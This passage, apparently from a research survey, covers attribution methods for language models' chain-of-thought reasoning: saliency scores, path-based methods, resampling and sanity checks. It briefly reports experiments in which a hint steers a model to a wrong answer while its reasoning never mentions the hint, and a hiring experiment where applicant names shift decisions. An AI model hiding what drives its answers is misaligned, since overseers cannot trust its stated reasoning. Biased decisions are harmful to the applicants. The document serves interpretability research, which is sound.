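Model size is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Pramanik and colleagues computed second derivatives for only the last six layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, but saliency scores need only first derivatives. Researchers repeating the experiment could sample 20 outputs per question under each prompting style, score the same question tokens in every output, and publish the scores along with the answers. They would also need questions that the model answers correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, so that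 they could measure the spread between answers and tell whether the scores behave differently when the reasoning goes wrong.

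## Influence that passes through the written reasoning

A question can influence an answer directly, when the model picks the answer token, and indirectly, through the reasoning the model has already written. Saliency scores like those in the 2023 experiment hold the written reasoning fixed, so they measure only the direct influence, which may be the smaller of the two with chain-of-thought prompting.

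### Splitting the derivative

Let $x$ be the embedding of one question token, $c$ the reasoning that the model writes and $a$ a chosen answer. The probability of the answer is an average over every text that the model might write first:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,c)$$

Both factors depend on $x$. Applying the product rule, and writing $\nabla p$ as $p\,\nabla\log p$, gives

$$\nabla p(a\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\Big[\underbrace{\nabla p(a\mid x,c)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{p(a\mid x,c)\,\nabla\log p(c\mid x)}_{\text{indirect}}\Big]$$

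Suppose $x$ is the embedding of "flips" in the question about Dana and Omar. Direct influence is the change in the probability of "no" when the embedding changes slightly and the reasoning stays the same word for word. Indirect influence arises because the same small change makes the model more or less likely to write "one flip, an odd number", which usually leads to "no".

Direct influence includes both attention from the answer token to the question and influence through the model's activations at the reasoning tokens. Those activations depend on the question even when the words of the reasoning are fixed, and the gradient passes through them. The gradient can't pass through the random sampling that chose each word.

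An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model reads a number $x$ and writes a single reasoning token $c$, which is 1 with probability $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and 0 otherwise. It then copies $c$ as its answer with probability 0.99, without using $x$ again. The table gives the terms for the answer 1 when $x=0$.

| Reasoning token | Probability of writing it | Probability of answering 1 | $\nabla\log p(c\mid x)$ | Direct term | Indirect term |
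|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.005 |

Every run gives $x$ a saliency score of zero, so the score is perfectly stable. But the true derivative is 0.245, the average of the indirect terms. Moving $x$ from −5 to 5 raises the probability of answering 1 from 1.7% to 98.3%, so $x$ controls the answer almost completely.

Researchers could estimate the indirect part by averaging the indirect terms over sampled runs, and this average approaches the right value as the number of runs grows. Computing the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x)$ takes one more backward pass through the model. The estimate is noisy, however. In this example the indirect terms have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is larger than the derivative itself, so an average over 20 runs would still have a standard error of 0.056.

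Subtracting a constant from $p(a\mid x,c)$ is a standard way to reduce the noise. It doesn't change the expected result, because the average of $\nabla\log p(c\mid x)$ over all texts is zero. If the constant is 0.5, both rows of the table give exactly 0.245. With real reasoning, some noise will remain, because the gradient of a long text's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and the variances of those terms add up. If each of 100 tokens contributes a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum has a standard deviation of 5.

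### Truncated sampling, logits and norms

The derivation assumes that the probabilities change smoothly with $x$. With top-k sampling, $p(c\mid x)$ must be the probability among the $k$ tokens kept, and the formula holds as long as small changes in $x$ keep the same tokens in the set. If a token crosses the cutoff, its probability jumps and the derivative doesn't exist there. With $k=10$, as in the 2023 experiment, the jump is often small because the tenth token tends to be unlikely.

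With greedy decoding ($k=1$), the whole effect of $x$ occurs at the jump. The model in the copying example writes 1 whenever $x$ is above zero and 0 whenever it is below, so the probability of answering 1 is 0.99 above zero and 0.01 below. The derivative of this probability is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so even an exact derivative would miss the influence of $x$.

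Saliency scores are usually computed from the gradient of a logit, while the formula above is for a probability. The average logit splits in the same way if every run uses the same target answer. Gradient × input also splits this way because it is a weighted sum of the gradient's coordinates.

Averaging gradient norms across runs hides cancellation between the gradients. If the direct gradient is $(1,0)$ in half of the runs and $(-1,0)$ in the other half, the average L1 norm is 1 but the average gradient is zero. Direct and indirect influence can also cancel, so a token with a large norm in every run may have little overall effect on the answer.

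### What a score holds fixed

Nguyen argues that an attribution score has no definite meaning until someone specifies an "attribution contract" of five things: the output to explain, the process that generates it, the features that can receive attribution, what stays fixed, and the number to differentiate. A fixed token still goes through the model at its actual value but can't receive a score.

To test how much the contract matters, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The model answered 120 factual questions from Natural Questions Open with greedy decoding, using at most 16 tokens per answer. Nguyen attributed the logit of each written token to all the tokens before it.

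| Tokens | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template markers | 36% |
| The model's own earlier output | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

Much of the attribution to the template went to the marker that opens the text, which has no content of its own. The model's output received slightly more attribution than the question, although the outputs were short answers and not chains of thought. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from this that the question mattered less than the model's earlier words, because the question also shaped those words.

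Suppose a summary contains a false claim, and the claim's attribution scores fall mainly on earlier words in the summary. This suggests a problem with how the model continues its own text, but a passage in the source document may have triggered the error. To find that passage, Nguyen would hold the written summary fixed and assign attribution only to the source document.

When Nguyen held the model's output fixed, the saliency ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The scores with and without the output held fixed had a rank correlation of 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average. Switching from logits to log-probabilities had a similar effect, with a rank correlation of 0.57.

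Holding the output fixed avoids the fallacy but still leaves out the prompt's indirect influence. Nguyen notes that the scores then add up to the prompt's contribution given the text already written, which is less than its full contribution.

Another of Nguyen's contracts comes closer. It explains the log-probability of everything the model wrote, reasoning and answer together, and attributes it to the prompt. The gradient of this quantity is related to the full influence on the answer:

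$$\nabla\log p(a\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x,a)\,\nabla\log p(c,a\mid x)$$

Here $p(c\mid x,a)$ is the share of runs with reasoning $c$ among the runs that answer $a$. Averaging the whole-text gradient over those runs therefore gives the total influence on the answer's log-probability. In the copying example, 99% of the runs that answer 1 have a gradient of 0.5 and the other 1% have a gradient of −0.5. The average is 0.49, which equals the derivative of the answer's probability (0.245) divided by that probability (0.5).

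This works only when averaged over runs. In a single run, the whole-text gradient explains why the model wrote that particular text. "Dana" might score highly because the reasoning repeats the name, even if any other name would have led to the same answer.

Researchers must also choose what to hold fixed inside the model. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and this choice is discrete, like sampling a word. Integrated gradients attributions should add up to the change in the model's output. With 200 steps, they missed that change by a median of 47% when the model chose its experts again at each step. Holding the original choice fixed reduced the error to 17%.

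### Following influence through one text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object to methods that link each generated token only to the prompt. Their alternative, CAGE, also measures how the generated tokens influence each other:

1. Use any existing attribution method to score how much each earlier token influenced each generated token.
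2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide the scores for each generated token by their sum so that they become shares that add up to 1.
3. Multiply the shares along every path from a prompt token to the answer, and add up the results.

If $A$ is the table of shares, with one row for each token being explained, the total influence is

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The matrix $A$ contains direct links between tokens, $A^2$ contains paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends because tokens can only influence later tokens.

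In an invented coin-flip example, the reasoning is the single word "odd". "Flips" has 90% of the influence on that word and "Dana" has 10%. The answer "no" gets 80% of its influence from "odd" and 10% from each of the two question words. The direct scores can't separate "flips" from "Dana", but the path totals can:

$$\text{flips: }0.1+0.8\times0.9=0.82\qquad\text{Dana: }0.1+0.8\times0.1=0.18$$

Because CAGE works with shares, it loses the size of an effect. If $x$ is the only prompt token in the copying example, it gets all the influence on a written 1, whether it changes the probability of that 1 a lot or hardly at all. Discarding negative scores causes another problem. With a signed gradient as the base method, $x$ scores 0.5 when the model writes 1 and −0.5 when it writes 0, so CAGE would keep the path in the first case and delete it in the second, although $x$ has the same effect on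 the draw in both.

Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because multiplying them along a path makes the totals unstable and lets scores cancel out. They report that CAGE was considerably less faithful when they relaxed either this rule or the rule that shares add up to 1. They acknowledge that adding up paths is a linear simplification and doesn't reproduce the model's internal computation.

CAGE was tested with five base methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured coverage, meaning how many of the needed sentences received a reasonable share of the attribution. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gains were much smaller for integrated gradients, the base method closest to a saliency score. On Qwen 3 8B, its coverage fell slightly from 0.582 to 0.580.

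That test is also easy to pass without distinguishing needed sentences from irrelevant ones. A needed sentence counts as covered if its share is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal split among the needed sentences. In the example Walker and Ewetz illustrate, the needed sentences are the odd-numbered ones. With three needed sentences and two irrelevant ones between them, the accepted range is 17% to 50%, so giving all five the same 20% share would earn a perfect score.

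Their deletion tests are more convincing. They removed prompt sentences in order of attribution and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average. Splitting attribution equally among the sentences wouldn't rank them, so it couldn't do well on this test.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, extend the idea to models that answer questions about images. Their method, VTRACE, also sums over all paths, but divides every score by the largest one in the table instead of making each row add up to 1. In one example, the important evidence was an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th out of 176 image patches, and following the single strongest path raised it to 51st. Summing over all paths raised it to 2nd, because the cap's influence had spread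 over many weak paths through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

AttriCoT, the method that Wei and colleagues propose in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, works by removing parts of the text. It divides the question and the output into units such as sentences. For each output unit $y_t$, it fits the linear model

$$\log P(y_t)\approx\sum_s\alpha_{s,t}I(x_s)+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}I(y_\tau)+\gamma_t$$

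The indicator $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the program has removed it. The coefficients $\alpha$ measure the influence of question units, and $\beta$ that of earlier output units. The program removes one unit at a time. After each removal, it runs the model once on the shortened text, without generating anything new, and records the average log-probability per token of every later unit.

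With the default of one removal per unit and no penalty on large coefficients, each coefficient is the drop in log-probability when its unit is removed. If removing "Dana flips the coin" lowers the average log-probability of "That makes one flip" from −0.2 to −1.5, the coefficient is 1.3.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with asking a language model to rank the units and with a masking method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). They removed the highest-ranked units and measured the fall in log-probability, so a larger area under the curve is better. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the area was 167 for AttriCoT, 161 for the better version of masking and 72 for the best of the prompted rankings. Across four reasoning models and five question sets, AttriCoT scored highest in nearly every comparison, losing narrowly to masking once, on logic puzzles.

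The comparison favours AttriCoT because the test removes units and measures log-probabilities, which is how AttriCoT computes its scores. The masking method instead blocks attention to a sentence and measures the change in the whole next-token distribution.

One also can't simply multiply the coefficients along a path, as CAGE does, because an $\alpha$ measures a change in a sentence's log-probability, while a $\beta$ measures the effect of removing a sentence. AttriCoT therefore shows the links between parts of a text, but not the question's total influence on the answer.

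The links still contain useful information about the question. The question's importance relative to earlier output was high at the start of the reasoning, fell over roughly the first third, then rose to a peak in the middle or later part. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer once they have one. If so, a score computed only at the answer token would miss most of that reading.

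### Regenerating the text

Path methods explain one finished text. To find out what the model would have written otherwise, researchers have to let it write again.

Bogdan and colleagues do this for each sentence of a reasoning text. They generate 100 continuations that keep sentence $S_i$ and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence $T_i$ in its place. They then compare the final answers:

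$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\big]$$

$A$ is the answer when the model keeps the sentence, and $A'$ is the answer when the model replaces it. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean nearly the same thing. If 90% of the continuations answer "no" with the original sentence and 50% do with a replacement, the importance is 0.51. Importance measures how much the answers changed but not whether they improved.

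The study used 20 texts from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were the most important by this measure.

By contrast, interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing an answer made calculations appear to matter most, because this method detects a step's influence only when the step makes the answer available. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20, but in sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer, 19. The forced-answer method missed the importance of this decision because deciding to do a calculation doesn't provide its result.

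*Thought Branches* deals with a complication in this approach. A model that loses a sentence often writes the same idea again later, which hides the effect of removing it. The researchers therefore also compute importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\big]$$

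Neither formula gives a score to the question. For that, researchers can change the question from $x$ to $x'$, generate new answers and split the difference into two parts, much as with the derivative:

$$p(a\mid x')-p(a\mid x)=\underbrace{\sum_c p(c\mid x')\big[p(a\mid x',c)-p(a\mid x,c)\big]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_c\big[p(c\mid x')-p(c\mid x)\big]p(a\mid x,c)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Measuring the indirect part requires putting reasoning written for one question after the other question. *Thought Branches* includes an experiment of this kind. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without one. The hint always favoured a wrong option, for example by saying that a professor thought the answer was B. The researchers selected 40 problems in which the hint made the model choose that option at least ten percentage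 points more often. For each problem, they picked one reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

They cut each text after every sentence, placed the part before the cut after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 completions per cut point. The more of the text they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The second prompt contained no hint, so any influence the hint still had must have passed through the written words.

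The researchers chose texts that ended in the hinted answer, so the size of this increase doesn't estimate the hint's average indirect influence. The model sometimes reasons its way to that answer without a hint, and transplanting such a text would presumably make the answer more common too. A useful control would transplant texts with the same answer from the runs without a hint. There is some separate evidence that the hint changed the reasoning, because the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often with a hint.

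Another experiment in *Thought Branches* estimates the indirect share. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant, and the researchers changed only the name on the résumé. On average over eight résumés, the presence or absence of certain kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of White men. If that figure is right, a saliency score for the name that holds the reasoning fixed would miss about three-quarters of the name's effect. But the figure comes from a regression, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

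### Cost and omissions

The texts that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The table gives the estimated work of explaining one text of this average length, with six more sentences in the question.

| Method | Computation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | One forward and one backward pass | Indirect influence |
| CAGE with 20-step integrated gradients | About 2,900 forward and backward passes | Negative influence, the size of effects and other possible texts |
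| AttriCoT | About 150 forward passes | Total influence along paths and other possible texts |
| Resampling 100 times at each sentence | 14,400 new continuations, or about 30 million generated tokens | The influence of individual question words |

Bogdan and colleagues ignored sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer, which reduced the computation they needed. The amount of computation required still limits research. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which used 50 samples at each reasoning step, mainly covers models without long hidden reasoning for this reason.

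Measuring the total influence of one question word requires much less compute. It takes 100 runs with the word and 100 with a replacement, or about 840,000 tokens for texts of this length. But 100 runs per version are too few to detect small effects, because the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of seven percentage points when the answers are split about evenly. The result also depends on the replacement word, since replacing "flips" with "drops" measures a different effect from replacing it with "ignores".

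### How much answers depend on the reasoning

Indirect influence matters only if the answer depends on what the model wrote. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this on a task much like CoinFlip. Models tracked four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and wrote the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue.

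The largest Qwen3 models, with 14 billion parameters, followed the altered step to its wrong conclusion 97 to 100% of the time. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so only 16 to 18% of the time, partly because they couldn't track the letters reliably anyway. Without written steps, every capable model performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps. For these problems, nearly all the influence of the starting arrangement must pass through the text.

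Models that can reason more freely often recover from changes to their written reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters and other material into the reasoning of nine open models. They used only problems that all the models could solve and sampled eight continuations after each change. The models usually still reached the right answer, although early changes did more damage than late ones.

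This is compatible with Xin's result, because the box-swap format leaves no room to express doubt or start again, whereas the models in the other study could write "wait" and recheck their work. Irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning. The models recovered by writing more text, so their answers could still depend heavily on the reasoning as a whole. Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy even though it kept the meaning, so the wording mattered too.

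Some parts of the written reasoning influence the answer more than others. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and forced an answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which was on average nearer the middle of the text than the end. Later sentences hardly changed that confidence. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) similarly found that five reasoning models produced 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

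Scalena and colleagues also altered 20% of the numbers in one model's solutions to competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. However, they deleted the later text when they changed the early numbers and kept the early text intact when they changed the later ones, so the two conditions differ in more than the position of the changes. They also excluded texts where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so their results apply only to cases where reasoning helped.

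The jump isn't universal. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measured how often new continuations from a given point reached the same final answer. Commitment to that answer built up over much of the reasoning, with a step where the model first tried out a value. The two results may be compatible, because forced answers and new continuations measure different things, as the binary digits example shows.

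*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises another difficulty for tests that alter the reasoning. It proposes that a model reading a finished chain of thought relies mostly on an explicit statement of the answer, such as "so the coin now shows tails", and less on the steps before it. Altering a calculation would then have little effect if the stated answer remained, even if the model had needed the calculation to write that statement. A saliency score at the answer token has the same limitation, because it can highlight the last sentence but miss the steps that produced it.

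Sometimes the model may not need the written steps at all. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal numbers at each position into likely words. For one question, the tool ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, about three-quarters of the way through the layers of Gemma-3-4B-it, before the model had written any reasoning, including the word "Australia". The question alone was therefore enough to produce the answer internally, and some of the question's influence could bypass the written reasoning. The model may not use that early result, however. Researchers could test this by replacing the reasoning with a text that leads to another capital and checking which city the model names.

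## When stability is evidence that an explanation reflects the computation

Stability supports an explanation only if there is separate evidence about what the model did. For example, "flips" might get the same score in twenty runs. If the model used the word in the same way each time, the scores should agree. But if the word's influence changed from run to run, some of the scores must be wrong.

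### Four cases

| | Scores stay the same | Scores change |
|---|---|---|
| Computation stays the same | Correct | The method adds variation of its own |
| Computation changes | The scores miss the change | Correct, if they change in the right way |

Here, "computation" means only a word's influence on one answer token, which is all that the score for a word such as "flips" concerns. Two runs with different reasoning always differ in some internal numbers, but the word may still matter equally in both. For example, if the model counts the flips in one run and tracks which side of the coin is up in the next, "flips" may have the same influence each time, and its score should stay the same. The word may have almost no direct influence when the model only repeats a conclusion it has already written, and its score should then be close to zero.

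The letter-counting method from the background section is perfectly stable in both rows of the table, even though its scores do not depend on the model.

Instability is more informative than stability. If three equivalent runs give "flips" scores of 1.0, 0.1 and −0.7, at most one of those scores can be right. Suppose half of all attribution methods are faithful, and that faithful methods pass a stability test 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 60%. A pass then raises the probability that a method is faithful from 50% to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. If unfaithful methods also passed 90% of the time, the probability would stay at 50% whatever the result.

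Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, without endorsing them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Stability tests rely on the assumption about similar inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a very large number of inputs.

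Attribution scores that change between similar inputs may still reflect the computation, because the model's reasoning may have changed too, as Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They tested this with a two-part film-review classifier, in which one part selects 20% of the words and the other sees only those words. This let them see which words the classifier used without relying on an attribution method.

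They then searched for small rewordings that kept the meaning and the predicted label but changed the selected words. They found a version with no overlap between the old and new selections for 31.8% of the reviews when they could alter up to 10% of the words, and for 50.5% when they could alter up to 20%. These results show that the same label is weak evidence of the same reasoning. The figures don't measure how often reasoning changes in ordinary use, because they searched for the worst cases and the classifier sees only two words of a ten-word review.

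Matching answers are stronger evidence of similar reasoning when more answers are possible. Two random guesses at a yes/no question agree half the time, so two runs that both answer "no" may have little else in common. Two runs that both reach 300 in the lemon problem are more likely to have done similar things. Ju and colleagues also suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, because the model's reasoning is more random in those cases.

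### Four explanations of the tight clusters

Wu and colleagues interpret the tighter clusters as a sign that the model uses the question more consistently when it reasons. This is one possible explanation, but smaller scores could produce the same plots. So could a model that takes its answer from the written reasoning, since the question would then have little direct influence in any run. The scores might also depend mainly on the words and the model's architecture, and hardly at all on what the model learned.

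The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Spread relative to score size | Ranking after randomising the weights | Replacing a high-scoring question word, reasoning fixed | Exchanging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady use of the question | Falls | Changes | Clear effect of similar size in every run | The question still affects the answer |
| Smaller scores | Stays about the same | Changes | Smaller effect, in line with the scores | No clear prediction |
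| Answer read from the reasoning | No clear prediction | Changes | Almost no effect | The answer follows the reasoning |
| Method insensitive to the model | No clear prediction | Stays similar | No more effect than a random word | No clear prediction |

The question's saliency scores can shrink for more than one reason at once. If the model took its answer from the generated reasoning, the question's scores would shrink, but the sentence that states the conclusion should keep a high score. Dilution by length should shrink the scores of the generated tokens as well, so those scores help distinguish the two causes.

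### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether an attribution method depends on the model. In the first, they replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the attributions before and after. In the second, they trained the same kind of model on shuffled labels. An attribution that stays the same in either test can't be explaining what the model learned.

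Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, failed because its images barely changed however many layers had random weights. Gradient × input had mixed results. A picture of a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But randomising the weights scrambled the signs, so the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero.

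Results for text also depend on whether the scores keep their signs. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT to classify film reviews, then randomised it layer by layer. They scored each token by summing its positive and negative integrated gradients values. Similarity to the original scores dropped to around zero as soon as they randomised the top layer.

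Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, got a much less reassuring result with gradient norms, which have no sign. They compared the top 25% of tokens between pairs of models, dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would score about 14%. The table shows averages over four models and four datasets.

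| Attribution method | Two trained models that differ in their random starting weights | A trained model and a copy with a randomised output head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients (norm) | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values | 65% | 29% |

When explanations were plain gradient norms, a trained model's scores were as similar to the randomised copy's as to those of a second trained model that made nearly all the same predictions. But the randomised copy kept the trained model's encoder, which holds most of the weights. The result is therefore weaker evidence that gradient norms are insensitive to the model, because the scores may reflect something real in the encoder.

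A short calculation shows why norms survive this kind of randomisation. Suppose the logit is $w\cdot h(x)$, where $h$ is the encoder's output and $w$ contains the weights of the head. The gradient at token $i$ is $J_i^{\top}w$, where $J_i$ is the table of derivatives of $h$ with respect to that token's embedding $x_i$. If the entries of $w$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

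$$E\big[(J_i^{\top}w)\cdot x_i\big]=0,\qquad E\big[\lVert J_i^{\top}w\rVert_2^2\big]=\sigma^2\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$. Gradient × input averages to zero, but the norm still reflects how strongly the encoder responds to the token. If $\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2$ is 9 for "flips" and 1 for "Dana", "flips" will usually get the higher norm even though the head has learned nothing. The L1 norm behaves similarly.

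This matters for the 2023 result because the clusters in the smaller models were usually clearest in the L1 norms. However, gradient × input, which gives signed scores, usually did much worse than the norm in Zafar and colleagues' deletion tests.

A randomised model can't write sensible reasoning, so to run the check on chain-of-thought outputs, researchers would score the same stored texts with the trained and the randomised model. They should compare the two rankings of the question tokens and repeat the stability measurement with the randomised model. If the relative spread falls just as much with random weights, the tighter clusters come from the text and the architecture. They should randomise the lower layers as well as the output layer because, according to the calculation, randomising the output layer alone may change a norm very little.

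Passing the check proves less than failing it does, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing necessary but not sufficient. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the data. Guided backpropagation also passed on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Scoring larger units may help. In similar tests, *More Than Words* (2021) found that scores for whole sentences were mostly more robust than scores for tokens. With SHAP and BERT on film reviews, two equivalent models chose the same top 25% of sentences in 53% of cases. Exact matches are easier with sentences, since the top quarter of a four-sentence review is a single sentence. For a coin flip, researchers could score "Dana flips the coin" as one unit, but they would no longer know which word mattered.

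### Deleting words and rescoring the same answer

A deletion test removes or replaces a high-scoring word and measures how much the output changes. Nguyen argues that the test should match the attribution it checks. For a saliency score computed with the reasoning fixed, this means changing only the question, keeping the stored reasoning, and remeasuring the logit of the original answer. If the model writes new reasoning after the change, the test measures the word's total influence, and a score that faithfully measures only direct influence could fail it.

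In Nguyen's experiment with short factual answers, removing tokens in order of their integrated gradients scores beat random orders for 91% of the answer tokens, and adding them back in order of score beat random orders for 78%. This was the same model whose attributions failed to add up to the change in output, but the size of that error was only weakly correlated with these results (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). An attribution can therefore rank tokens usefully even when its scores don't sum to the change in output.

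However, beating a random order is only weak evidence that an explanation reflects the computation. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens from film reviews until BERT changed its prediction. On average, they had to remove 50% of the tokens when they ordered them by gradient norm, and 61% when the order was random. But every attribution method still beat the random order when they randomised the model's output head. A deletion test therefore needs the randomised model as a second baseline.

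The deletion method also affects the result. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on the same classifier. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time, Marg averages over likely replacements, and HEDGE blanks out the surrounding words and measures the prediction from what remains. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table.

| What the test does to the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
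|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blanks out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that deletion tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods, and that researchers shouldn't use them to rank methods. That conclusion seems too strong for the question here, because replacing "flips" with "ignores" and watching the "no" logit fall is a real intervention on the model, even if another replacement would give a different number. But researchers should use several replacements, and they shouldn't rely on zeroing embeddings to test gradient × input, because gradient × input is a linear estimate of the effect of zeroing them.

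Deleting words can also produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Soft deletion is meant to avoid this by blanking each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this creates a bias, because a method with higher average scores keeps or removes more of the text and so may get a better result even if it ranks the words no better. Two of the three metrics in the HETA decoding test, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, have this bias.

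The bias would also affect a comparison of prompting styles. If reasoning halved every score, a test that removes words in proportion to their scores would remove half as many, and the diluted scores would look less faithful. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that they have the same average:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens, the scores lie between 0 and 1, and $\pi$ is the chosen average. If two tokens score 0.64 and 0.16 and $\pi=0.6$, then $\alpha=0.5$ turns the scores into 0.8 and 0.4. The order stays the same, and both methods now lose or keep the same expected amount of text. In their experiments, no method was best overall on the corrected version of Soft-NS.

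Blanking the whole question before testing single words is also useful. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on a multiple-choice reading test and then removed the questions, leaving the passages and the answer options. The model kept its original prediction in 64% of cases. A map of the important words in those questions would look sensible to a reader but might have little to do with the model's answer.

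### Exchanging the reasoning

Exchanging reasoning between two runs of the same question tests nothing, because the prompt is identical and each exchange simply recreates the other run. The question has to differ too. In one version of the coin-flip question, Dana flips the coin and Omar doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the other, both flip it, so the answer is "yes". Researchers can pair each question with each reasoning text and measure the "no" logit minus the "yes" logit. Here is an invented result:

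| | Reasoning written for one flip | Reasoning written for two flips |
|---|---|---|
| Question with one flip | 5.0 | −4.0 |
| Question with two flips | 4.6 | −4.4 |

Changing the question moves the difference by 0.4, compared with 9 for changing the reasoning, so the model gets its answer almost entirely from the reasoning text. If it still used the question directly, the two rows would be much further apart. The crossed design instead keeps the question fixed and varies the answer token.

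The exchanged texts contradict their questions, so a capable model might react to the contradiction itself. Measuring the answer token immediately prevents the model from writing a correction, but the model may still become less certain. Xin's box-swapping test supports the same conclusion as the invented result, but freer reasoning might show more direct influence.

A model that reads its answer from the text can still have faithful saliency scores, as in the copying example, where the direct influence really was zero.

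### Comparing attribution methods

Wu and colleagues cite *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna and colleagues (2022), as a precedent for the differences between their gradient methods. If two methods are meant to measure the same influence but rank the words differently, at least one of them is wrong, even if both are stable.

In the HETA experiments, for example, Pramanik and colleagues ran ten attribution methods on the DSA texts. Five gave the irrelevant story more attribution on average than the evidence, and the other five gave it less. Each method ranked the two in the same order on all four models. A researcher who used only one method would see a consistent result and not know that five of the other nine methods gave the opposite one.

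Sometimes the methods disagree because they measure different things. Nguyen computed integrated gradients for the probability of a token and for the logarithm of that probability. Although these two quantities always rise and fall together, the two resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.47. A comparison should therefore hold the target, the differentiated quantity and the eligible tokens constant.

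Agreement between scores is also limited evidence, especially when the scores share the same gradients, as the four in the 2023 experiment do. Agreement between a gradient score and a replacement test is more informative because the two can fail for different reasons.

### Checking the tests themselves

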